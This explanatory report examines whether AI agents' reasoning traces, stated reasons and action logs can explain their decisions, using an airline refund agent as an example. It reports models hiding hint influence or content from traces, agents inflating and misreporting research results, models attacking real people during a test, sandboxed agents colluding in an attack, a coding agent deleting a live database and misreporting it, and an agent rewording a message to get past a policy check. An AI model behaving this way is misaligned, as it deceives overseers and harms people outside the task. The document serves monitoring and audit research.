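DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgement rate in Young's other study, but in this one it was among the models that revealed the least in their answers. In 92.5 per cent of its cases, the hint words appeared only in the trace. An airline that chose this model for its informative traces but kept only the messages sent to customers would lose nearly all of the benefit.

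The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Traces often run to thousands of words, which gives ordinary terms like "source" and "pattern" more chances to appear. The visible answers were responses to exam questions, and nobody had asked the model to explain its choice. Some models would also have picked the same wrong answer without the hint, so they had no influence to acknowledge.

A model can mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a relevant word appeared in at least one of the two texts in nearly 98 per cent of cases. *Lie to Me* used another model to judge the full reasoning, and found an acknowledgement for only 53.9 per cent of the answers that this kind of hint had changed. The different methods may explain some of this gap, but a model can easily write that the professor favours B, work through the question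 and present B as its own conclusion. The airline's agent could likewise mention that Marta complains often and then give a different reason for the refusal.

Agents' reports on longer projects show the same gap between trace and final account. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement, but only 15 per cent after the researchers allowed for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

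Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than this. The agents had repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score, and their transcripts showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both agents described their methods in detail but left out that those methods did little or drew on earlier work, though Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue.

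This evidence comes from one task and a handful of agents, but the agents were recent models doing long, independent work. It also shows the value of an action log. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, probably knew of the human method from its training. It didn't mention the method in its account, but it had searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation. An auditor could find that search in the log without relying on anything the agent wrote about itself.

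### Asking questions after the action

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that monitors did better when researchers asked a model follow-up questions and also gave the monitor the reasoning the model wrote in reply. A *monitor* here is a person or, more often, another AI system that looks for signs of misbehaviour. The result supports asking follow-up questions as well as keeping the model's original reasoning.

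In one case, a model's answers to direct questions revealed what its reasoning during the task had obscured. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results for other companies' models.

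The investigators learned this by asking the model about the consequences of the action. Asking for its motive might only have produced the same bad justification again. For Marta's complaint, airline staff could similarly ask the agent "Who cancelled the outbound flight?" and check its answer. Asking "Why did you refuse the refund?" would invite the agent to defend itself. If the agent correctly identifies who cancelled the flight and still refuses the refund, staff know where to look for the fault.

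A model may also decline to explain. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested models on 100 prompts that asked for their reasoning. On 99 of them, GPT-5 gave the answer but declined to share its reasoning, which no other model in the study did. The researchers based their definition of such a refusal partly on GPT-5's responses, which may have raised its count. Still, an operator that promises reasons on request should first check that its model will supply them.

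Even a model willing to explain itself may have no special knowledge of why it acted. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, without access to information about how it reached its decision. If it answers Marta weeks later, it also has only the stored file, so any cause not recorded there is lost.

Reasoning written before an action did not necessarily cause it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines cases where a model's answer is fixed before it writes its reasoning, so the reasoning justifies a decision already made. Asking for explanations can also make models less accurate, according to studies cited in *From Plausible to Actionable*. An airline that instructs its agent to write reasons should therefore compare the agent's error rates before and after the change.

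On balance, the evidence favours saving the trace and the stated reason when the agent acts, then asking questions about cases that look wrong. An airline that saves nothing can only ask questions afterwards. The most useful experiment for this choice would take actions with a known cause and compare the reason saved at the time with one that a fresh copy of the model writes weeks later. No such result seems to be available.

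### Whether an incomplete trace is still useful

A trace can be worth reading even if it omits part of the truth. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring traces can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. OpenAI considers faithfulness too strict a requirement for this purpose, and hard or even impossible to measure. It aims instead for *monitorability*, meaning how well a monitor can detect specific properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm.

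The case for reasoning traces is strongest on difficult tasks, because a model that must write out intermediate steps to solve a problem can't easily leave all of them out of its trace. As Young notes, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has argued that traces can be informative even when they are not fully faithful.

*Position* cites a 2025 paper by Barez and colleagues for the claim that traces are "imprecise, fragile, and misleading" as a tool for understanding or monitoring models, because nothing guarantees that they match the process behind the decision. A trace that leaves out the decisive factor may be worse than no trace if it leads an auditor to stop looking.

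The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a monitor needs only a clue that something went wrong, while a customer like Marta needs the actual reason. Suppose a monitor that reads traces catches 60 of every 100 wrongful refusals. The airline can then correct 60 mistakes it would otherwise have missed. But if it sent those traces to customers as explanations, the other 40 customers might receive an account that omits the real cause.

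Marta's refund is also an easy problem. The agent has to look up a flight, choose one of three causes and apply a rule, which a current model can probably do without writing anything down. So the airline can't rely much on the argument from difficulty for routine refunds, even if it works well for long research projects or complicated fraud investigations.

### The UK AI Security Institute's findings

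According to two 2026 reports from the UK AI Security Institute, models can solve a growing range of problems without written reasoning. The earlier report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. It called reasoning traces the most informative signal monitors currently have. Watching only actions gives a minimum level of oversight, which works when a harmful action is obviously harmful, but a wrongful refusal usually looks the same as a correct one.

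The main concern in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* is that this oversight depends on features of current models that developers could easily lose, such as reasoning in readable text. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. The experts disagreed about several of them. They differed on whether new designs that reason entirely in internal numbers will replace today's, and on whether monitoring actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm.

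By December, the Institute had measurements from its pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests had managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

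Recent models could also leave specified content out of their traces when researchers told them to, though the models had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The Institute had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

Models now often consider that they may be in a test. In one evaluation before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 per cent of runs. During testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

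The 96 per cent figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect more directly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity connected its awareness of a test to a specific choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

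Faithfulness tests have this problem too. A model that recognises a planted hint as part of a test might mention it more readily than it would mention a note in a real customer's file. The airline can reduce this risk by replaying real requests with one detail changed, since these look more like ordinary work than exam questions do.

### How training affects stated reasons

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning traces contained, which gave monitors more reason to trust the traces. By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how much models could do without a trace and how well they could control what they wrote in one. Models that were better at predicting text could do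 more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and training on text from other models could each increase control over the trace. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but they expect monitoring models through their traces to become harder as models become more intelligent.

A model trained on results alone can learn to use a shortcut without learning to report it, because nothing in such training rewards it for explaining itself. In the Anthropic hint study, according to Young, some models learned in training to exploit hints for higher scores but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

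If graders reward models for acceptable-looking reasons, the reasons can look better without any improvement in conduct. Even training for good behaviour can produce traces that look more responsible than they are. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied older models that departed from their assigned task. GPT-4o's traces were typically about the structure of a document and never mentioned the departure. Claude's contained responsible-looking reasoning about safety, but the model had replaced its task with a safety assessment. A monitor could notice this only by comparing the trace with the original instruction. An airline should therefore store each reason with the instructions and refund policy that the agent was following.

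A better approach is to reward testable accuracy. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* does this with counterfactual tests. It identifies which factors influence a decision, then rewards the model for mentioning those factors and omitting the others. In the airline's case, the agent would earn a reward for mentioning the note about complaints only when removing the note changed the result.

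Such training can cover only the factors someone thought to test. The experts in *Loss of Oversight* also disagreed about whether honesty learned in training would carry over to real use. An operator could leave some factors out of the training and test them in later audits. If the agent reported the note about complaints but still concealed the effect of a customer's language, the audit would show that it had learned which factors to mention, not to report accurately in general.

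### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look inside the model for causes of its behaviour that it never writes down. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called *activations*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built at Anthropic, that translates activations into ordinary text. The tool starts with two copies of the model. One learns to turn a list of activations into a description in words, and the other learns to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are accurate, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

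When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, a tool that describes the model's internal state in readable sentences revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. No one could have found this by reading the trace. But the tool's training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and its descriptions can be as persuasive as any other explanation, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

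In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, after previously focusing on a long-term effort to understand fully how neural networks work, would concentrate on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is a concern that monitors will catch less by reading what models write. Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Another reason is the growing need to investigate misbehaviour after it happens, which often means finding out what drove the model's decision.

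*Would this change your answer?* found that interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal workings, did not help explain the behaviour of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Anthropic's tools may work better on its own larger models, but an operator shouldn't assume that looking inside a model will reveal why it refused a refund.

Most operators couldn't use such tools anyway. An airline that rents a model over the internet usually receives only text, so it would depend on the developer to inspect the activations. But it can run counterfactual tests itself, because they need only a copy of the case, a way to change one detail and enough runs to tell a real effect from chance.

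## What agent logs reveal, miss and cost

The airline can rerun Marta's case with one detail changed only if it kept a record of the case. Its records also determine what investigators can find out after an unexpected accident. Such accidents are becoming more common, or at least better known. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) identifies 199 suitable incidents in which an agent's own action caused harm or served an attacker. Of these, 63 were first reported in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026.

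### What investigators have learned from records

The most widely covered incident is an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents inside *sandboxes*, closed-off computer environments. METR read the agents' messages and transcripts and, according to Wang and colleagues, found that agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat and noticed agents in other sandboxes. One of them opened a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and 700 joined the attack.

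The agents' messages to each other showed that their cooperation began with a request for help. A log of network connections would not have shown this, though it might have identified the machines the agents attacked. Because the agents wrote the messages to each other while they worked, the messages may be more informative than an account written for an auditor.

An agent's own account of what happened can also be wrong. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission, and it misreported its actions. So when Wang and colleagues rebuild an incident, they ignore the agent's report and have a program inspect the files and databases the agent leaves behind.

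Researchers rebuilt the Replit incident in two versions. In one, the software's tests used the live database, which was the cause given in the published report. In the other, they used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the first version and in none of the 15 sessions with the second. This supports the published explanation, but nobody outside Replit can check it against the company's logs.

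Stated reasons would probably have added little in many of these cases. In 62 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, there was no attacker, and the agent did its task but missed an ordinary hazard. "I am running the tests to check my fix" would be a sensible and true reason for the command that wiped the database. To see the danger, a supervisor would have needed the settings file that connected the tests to the live data.

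An agent may also lose information that should have stopped it from acting. An assistant built with OpenClaw, a tool for running personal agents, condensed its earlier conversation to save space and lost an instruction to only suggest deletions. It then deleted more than 200 e-mails. The assistant could not have mentioned the lost instruction when explaining the deletions, but an investigator could find the loss by comparing the stored conversation before and after condensing.

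Written reasons are more useful when the agent has a false belief. One experimental coding agent must label each command's purpose and write a reason before it can run the command. In one trial, it had to repair a script that summarised orders and wrote that there should be four different customers. The correct number was seven, because the instructions asked for every customer across all the orders. The mistake was not visible in the commands, but the agent had written it down one step before the run ended. A supervisor reading the reasons could have stepped in. The work then failed its final check. The tool's developer chose to publish this single run, so it does not indicate how often reasons expose such errors.

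The labels also allow a simpler check that software can do without a human reader. If the agent labels a command "collect information" and the command deletes a file, the software can reject it without understanding the task. An airline could also reject a cancellation that its agent had labelled as a lookup. This check would not have helped Marta, because "change of plan" was a valid entry even though it was false.

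Investigators often need both an agent's transcripts and the history of changes to the code. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) covers eight incidents in which a team used an agent to fix problems with a live database. The paper reconstructs the agent's successive theories from transcripts of its reasoning and answers, and uses the code history to identify which fixes the agent later corrected or reversed. Five of the eight incidents began with a false start. A reader with only the transcripts might have mistaken a theory the agent stated confidently for a successful repair, and the code history alone could not explain why the agent had tried a particular fix.

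All these people read the records after something had gone wrong. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched logs or reasoning traces while their agents were working. The researchers think this is because the developers gave agents small tasks and could review the finished work instead. One developer said the agent was wrong "10% of the time" about why it had done something.

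### What public documents say about checking and repair

Published descriptions of agents usually explain how they record actions, but rarely explain what anyone can do about a bad action. Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other documents, including technical manuals and governance frameworks, and noted whether each described certain functions clearly, partly or not at all.

| Function | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
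|---|---|---|---|
| A record of the agent's actions | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independent checking of the result | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery from a harmful action | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The standards were fairly strict. A promise of human review with no specified timing counted only as a partial description of a checkpoint. Having a model check its own work did not automatically count as an independent check, because the model can repeat its mistake. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, because a retry does nothing about what the agent has already done, such as sending an e-mail.

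These figures describe documents, not the agents that companies use. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their technical detail, so the sample is not representative. A company may also have a good complaints procedure that it never describes in a technical paper. One person did the coding, and no second coder has checked it. This matters because many of the descriptions were partial. If a second coder had counted half of them as clear, the figure for independent checking would have been 22 instead of 4.

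Even so, the table supports Shi and DiFranzo's warning about logging. Records are the most visible part of these systems, so a company can respond to criticism by recording more without giving anyone the power to stop or reverse an action.

### Explanations built from a log

Vineis and colleagues build explanations from the stored record of a run. Their method first divides the user's goal into separate requirements. It then looks for support for each requirement at every step, and treats information returned by a tool separately from information supplied by the agent.

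In Marta's case, one requirement would be to establish who cancelled the outbound flight. If the agent looked up the flight and found that the airline had cancelled it, the report should show that the agent had the right evidence but did not act on it. An engineer would fix that fault differently from a failure to look up the flight.

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 records of agents answering research questions. A person wrote reference versions of 32 of them. On a strict measure from 0 to 1, reports made with the method averaged 0.82 against the reference versions. Reports from the same language model scored 0.06 when the researchers simply asked it to fill in the same form. People also compared short narratives with the original records. They judged 12 of the 26 narratives that a model wrote directly from the records to be unfaithful, but none of the 32 made with the full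 method.

The study gives operators reason to be cautious about using another AI system to grade such explanations. An AI judge approved of the overall quality of 83 per cent of the directly written narratives, while people approved of only 22 per cent. An airline relying on that judge could have concluded that a simple prompt was good enough.

The method scored 0.90 and 0.84 on two agents whose records included their tool calls, but only 0.64 on a third whose records were mainly reasoning. The third agent contributed just eight records and differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the method works better with tool calls than with reasoning. And no method can recover a cause that the log omits. The experiments used question-answering tasks, so the method might do better or worse on refunds.

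### Why an intact log may still be incomplete

Before relying on a log, an auditor needs to know that nobody has altered it. Most protections use a *hash*, a short string of characters calculated from a piece of text. Changing even one letter produces a different hash. In a *hash chain*, each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it.

If somebody at the airline changes the cause in entry 40 from "change of plan" to "missed flight", the hash of entry 40 will no longer match the one stored in entry 41. To hide the change, the person would have to rewrite entry 41, which would change its hash, and so on to the end of the log. The airline could do this because it controls the whole log. But if an outside auditor holds a copy of the latest hash, the rewritten log will not match it.

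This property is called *tamper-evidence*, meaning an outsider can detect a change to the records. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, distinguishes it from *tamper-resistance*, which only makes them hard to alter. Marta needs tamper-evidence because the organisation she is complaining about runs the system that resists changes.

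Making a log tamper-evident requires little time or data. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a logging system for agents that run on a person's own computer. The system combines hashes in pairs and repeats this until one hash represents the entire log. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000, it needs one 32-byte hash for each of the 14 levels, or 448 bytes. The median action took less than 1.3 milliseconds. The system prevents an agent from rewriting its history, but a person with full control of the computer could stop the software and rebuild the log.

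Zhang's system records only the actions that pass through it, so an agent with another route to a website or file could act without leaving an entry. A hash chain can reveal that somebody removed an entry from the middle of the log, but not that an action was never recorded.

A log entry may also be incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent querying a database but leaves out the query and the answer. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on information the log never records, nobody can use the log to decide whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries it contains. Suppose the airline forbids agents to cancel a shared booking without every passenger's consent. If the log has no field for consent, an investigator can't tell from it whether the agent should have cancelled Jonas's seat.

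The order of events can matter as much as the final action. In another example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an e-mail, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the successful attempt, an auditor can't tell an ordinary e-mail from one that the agent reworded to get past the check.

Missing entries are also easy to misread. Unless the software records every lookup, the airline's engineers can't conclude from a missing entry that the agent never looked up Marta's outbound flight. They could check the log against the flight-status system, which may keep its own list of requests. Comparing two independently kept records tests completeness better than any number of hashes in one of them.

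When there are no logs, investigators can sometimes still recover a little information. Nian and colleagues describe a technique that hides statistical patterns in agents' wording so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly in their main tests, but only 21 to 25 per cent after they removed all the agents' identifiers. Correct attribution still doesn't establish whether an agent followed a rule.

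### Proposed standards for logs and reasons

The FINOS guidance treats written reasons as an extra expense that only some uses justify. It describes four tiers.

| Tier | Suggested uses | What the operator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low-stakes work that people review, such as software development | Basic security events and a written justification for keeping so little |
| 1 | Moderate-stakes work and testing | Inputs, tool calls and outcomes, in enough detail to reproduce a problem |
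| 2 | Customer-facing decisions, regulated work and systems with a significant effect on the business | The above, plus reasons written before each tool call |
| 3 | High-risk transactions, safety-critical work and fully autonomous systems | The above, plus the full context and tamper-evident records |

FINOS wrote these tiers for banks, but the airline's refund agent would fall into Tier 2. The agent can refuse a refund without making a tool call, so the airline would also have to make it write a reason before each refusal.

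Keeping less can be safer, and FINOS recommends Tier 0 where the danger of leaking data outweighs the benefit of an audit. It offers no evidence that operators at the higher tiers catch more errors. Its division into tiers resembles the distinction Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) draw in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* between "activity journals" of actions and "decision journals" that include reasoning. They illustrate the idea with an imagined e-mail agent and have not tested it.

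*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is a more detailed proposal for the format of the log itself. Sharif submitted it in March 2026 as a draft standard to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is one person's proposal, which the IETF has not endorsed, and the March version was set to expire on 29 September 2026.

Under the draft, every entry would record the agent, its software version, the time, the type of action and the outcome. The entries would form a hash chain. For a decision, the log could also include the rule that governed it, the number of alternatives considered and the agent's confidence.

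Sharif would protect privacy by keeping the agent's reasoning out of the log, which could store only an optional hash of it. The log does have a field where a person who overrides the agent can explain why in ordinary words. An operator that wanted to keep the agent's reasoning would have to store it in a separate system with restricted access.

This arrangement could suit the write-and-file design. If Marta complains, the airline can retrieve the reason from the restricted system, and an auditor can compare its hash with the one in the log to confirm that nobody has rewritten it. But a hash can't be turned back into text. If the airline has deleted the reason, or never stored it, the auditor learns only that some text once existed. Nobody could have learned from the log alone that the coding agent believed there were four customers.

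### What it costs to write and read reasons

Language-model companies usually charge by the *token*, a piece of text typically a little shorter than a word. Suppose an airline's agent takes 100,000 actions a day and writes a 120-token explanation (about 90 words) for each. Suppose the model costs $15 per million tokens it writes, and a person needs 20 seconds to read each explanation. All four figures are assumptions, and an operator should substitute its own, especially the price.

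| Task | Calculation | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Writing every reason | 100,000 × 120 = 12 million tokens | $180 |
| Reading every reason | 100,000 × 20 seconds | 556 hours |
| Reading a random 1 per cent | 1,000 × 20 seconds | 5.6 hours |

Reading everything would take about 70 people working eight hours a day. At $30 an hour, they would cost nearly $17,000, more than 90 times as much as writing the reasons. The 20 seconds cover only reading, and checking a reason against the booking might take several minutes.

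The table leaves out some smaller drawbacks of writing reasons. A model that produces 60 tokens a second needs two seconds to write each reason, and the customer has to wait if the agent writes before it acts. By comparison, Nian and colleagues report that software for checking each tool call and signing the record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. An agent may also reread its earlier reasons at every later step of a task, and the operator pays for that text each time. Over 20 steps, the agent would read 22,800 extra tokens and write 2,400. Reading usually costs less per token than writing, but the operator could still spend more on reading unless old reasons are removed from the agent's working text.

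The reasons themselves take little storage. At four characters per token, 100,000 reasons a day take up about 48 megabytes, or less than 18 gigabytes a year. FINOS warns that its upper tiers generate enormous amounts of data, which is plausible if an operator also stores the model's full input. At 20,000 tokens of context per action, the total would be about 8 gigabytes a day.

The 1 per cent sample is affordable, but it can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose 50 of the day's 100,000 reasons are faulty. Each has a 99 per cent chance of being left out, so the chance of missing all 50 is about 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 per cent. If the airline's reader recognises only half of the faulty reasons they see, the chance of finding none rises to about 78 per cent.

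If the same fault continues at the same rate, the chance of finding at least one example rises to about 97 per cent over a week of daily samples. A week may be soon enough for a fault that costs customers a few euros each, but not for one that leaves people stranded abroad.

The airline could also sample only refusals. Suppose only 2,000 of the day's actions are refusals and all 50 faults are among them. By reading 1,000 refusals instead of 1,000 actions of every kind, the reader would see about 25 of the faulty reasons in the same 5.6 hours. The airline would need a good action log to identify the refusals. Reading only refusals would also miss any fault elsewhere, such as the cancellation of Jonas's seat, so the airline should probably keep a small random sample of the other actions.

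### Privacy, security and retention

A log can collect information from several well-protected systems in one place with weaker protection. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) points out that many monitoring tools are designed for companies that can send the text their agents handle to a central collector. For coding agents, that text may include private source code, passwords and unannounced features. For an airline's agents, it would include passengers' messages and perhaps their medical or payment details.

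Written reasons also create risks. An agent might copy a password or a passenger's diagnosis into a reason, where software that protects particular fields may miss it. An agent might also quote a customer's message that contains instructions for an AI system, and another AI system auditing the reasons could follow them. Hashes would not prevent either problem, because the reasons are useful only if somebody reads the original text.

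A hash can also reveal the data it is meant to protect. The airline's policy lists only three possible causes for a cancellation. If the log contains a plain hash of the cause alone, anyone can hash all three and see which one matches. The airline could prevent this by adding a secret random value to the text before hashing it. Sharif's draft rightly acknowledges that a hashed entry can still contain personal data.

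An operator that relies on its AI provider's copies of its records may find they have already been deleted. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a consultancy's guide, reports that OpenAI by default keeps records for 30 days for business customers who connect to its models through software, and keeps none for those who have a no-retention agreement. Under the 30-day default, the airline could still use the provider's copy if Marta complained after three weeks, but the copy would be gone if a regulator asked three months later.

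Sharif recommends keeping logs for at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others. When a person has the right to have their data erased, the operator would replace the entry with a marker that keeps the original entry's hash, so that the rest of the chain still works. Shi and DiFranzo suggest limiting how long records are kept for each type of action, and keeping particular records for longer once a dispute begins. This would help Marta, who knows about her refusal, more than Jonas, whose records might be deleted before he knows he has something to dispute.

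Some of these costs depend on whether the airline shows customers its reasons immediately or only when they ask. The table assumes that customers ask about 1 per cent of actions, and that checking whether a reason contains other people's private details before releasing it takes three minutes.

| Daily cost | Write and show | Write and file | Write when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the reasons | $180 | $180 | $1.80 |
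| Delay before each action | About 2 seconds | About 2 seconds | None |
| Storing the reasons | 48 megabytes | 48 megabytes | 0.5 megabytes |
| Checking private details before release | 5,000 hours | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Customers' reading time | 556 hours | 5.6 hours | 5.6 hours |
| An auditor's 1 per cent sample | 5.6 hours | 5.6 hours | No routine reasons to sample |

An airline would use software to remove private details, or restrict what the agent can put in a reason, and accept some mistakes rather than pay people for 5,000 hours of checking a day. Filing the reasons avoids most of this work and greatly reduces the number of people who might see something they shouldn't. But writing and storage cost the same as under write and show, and a thief who broke into the files would find just as many reasons. Writing reasons only when asked would save the airline about $178 a day in writing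 costs and remove most of the additional risk from theft, although the action log would still contain much of the same private information.
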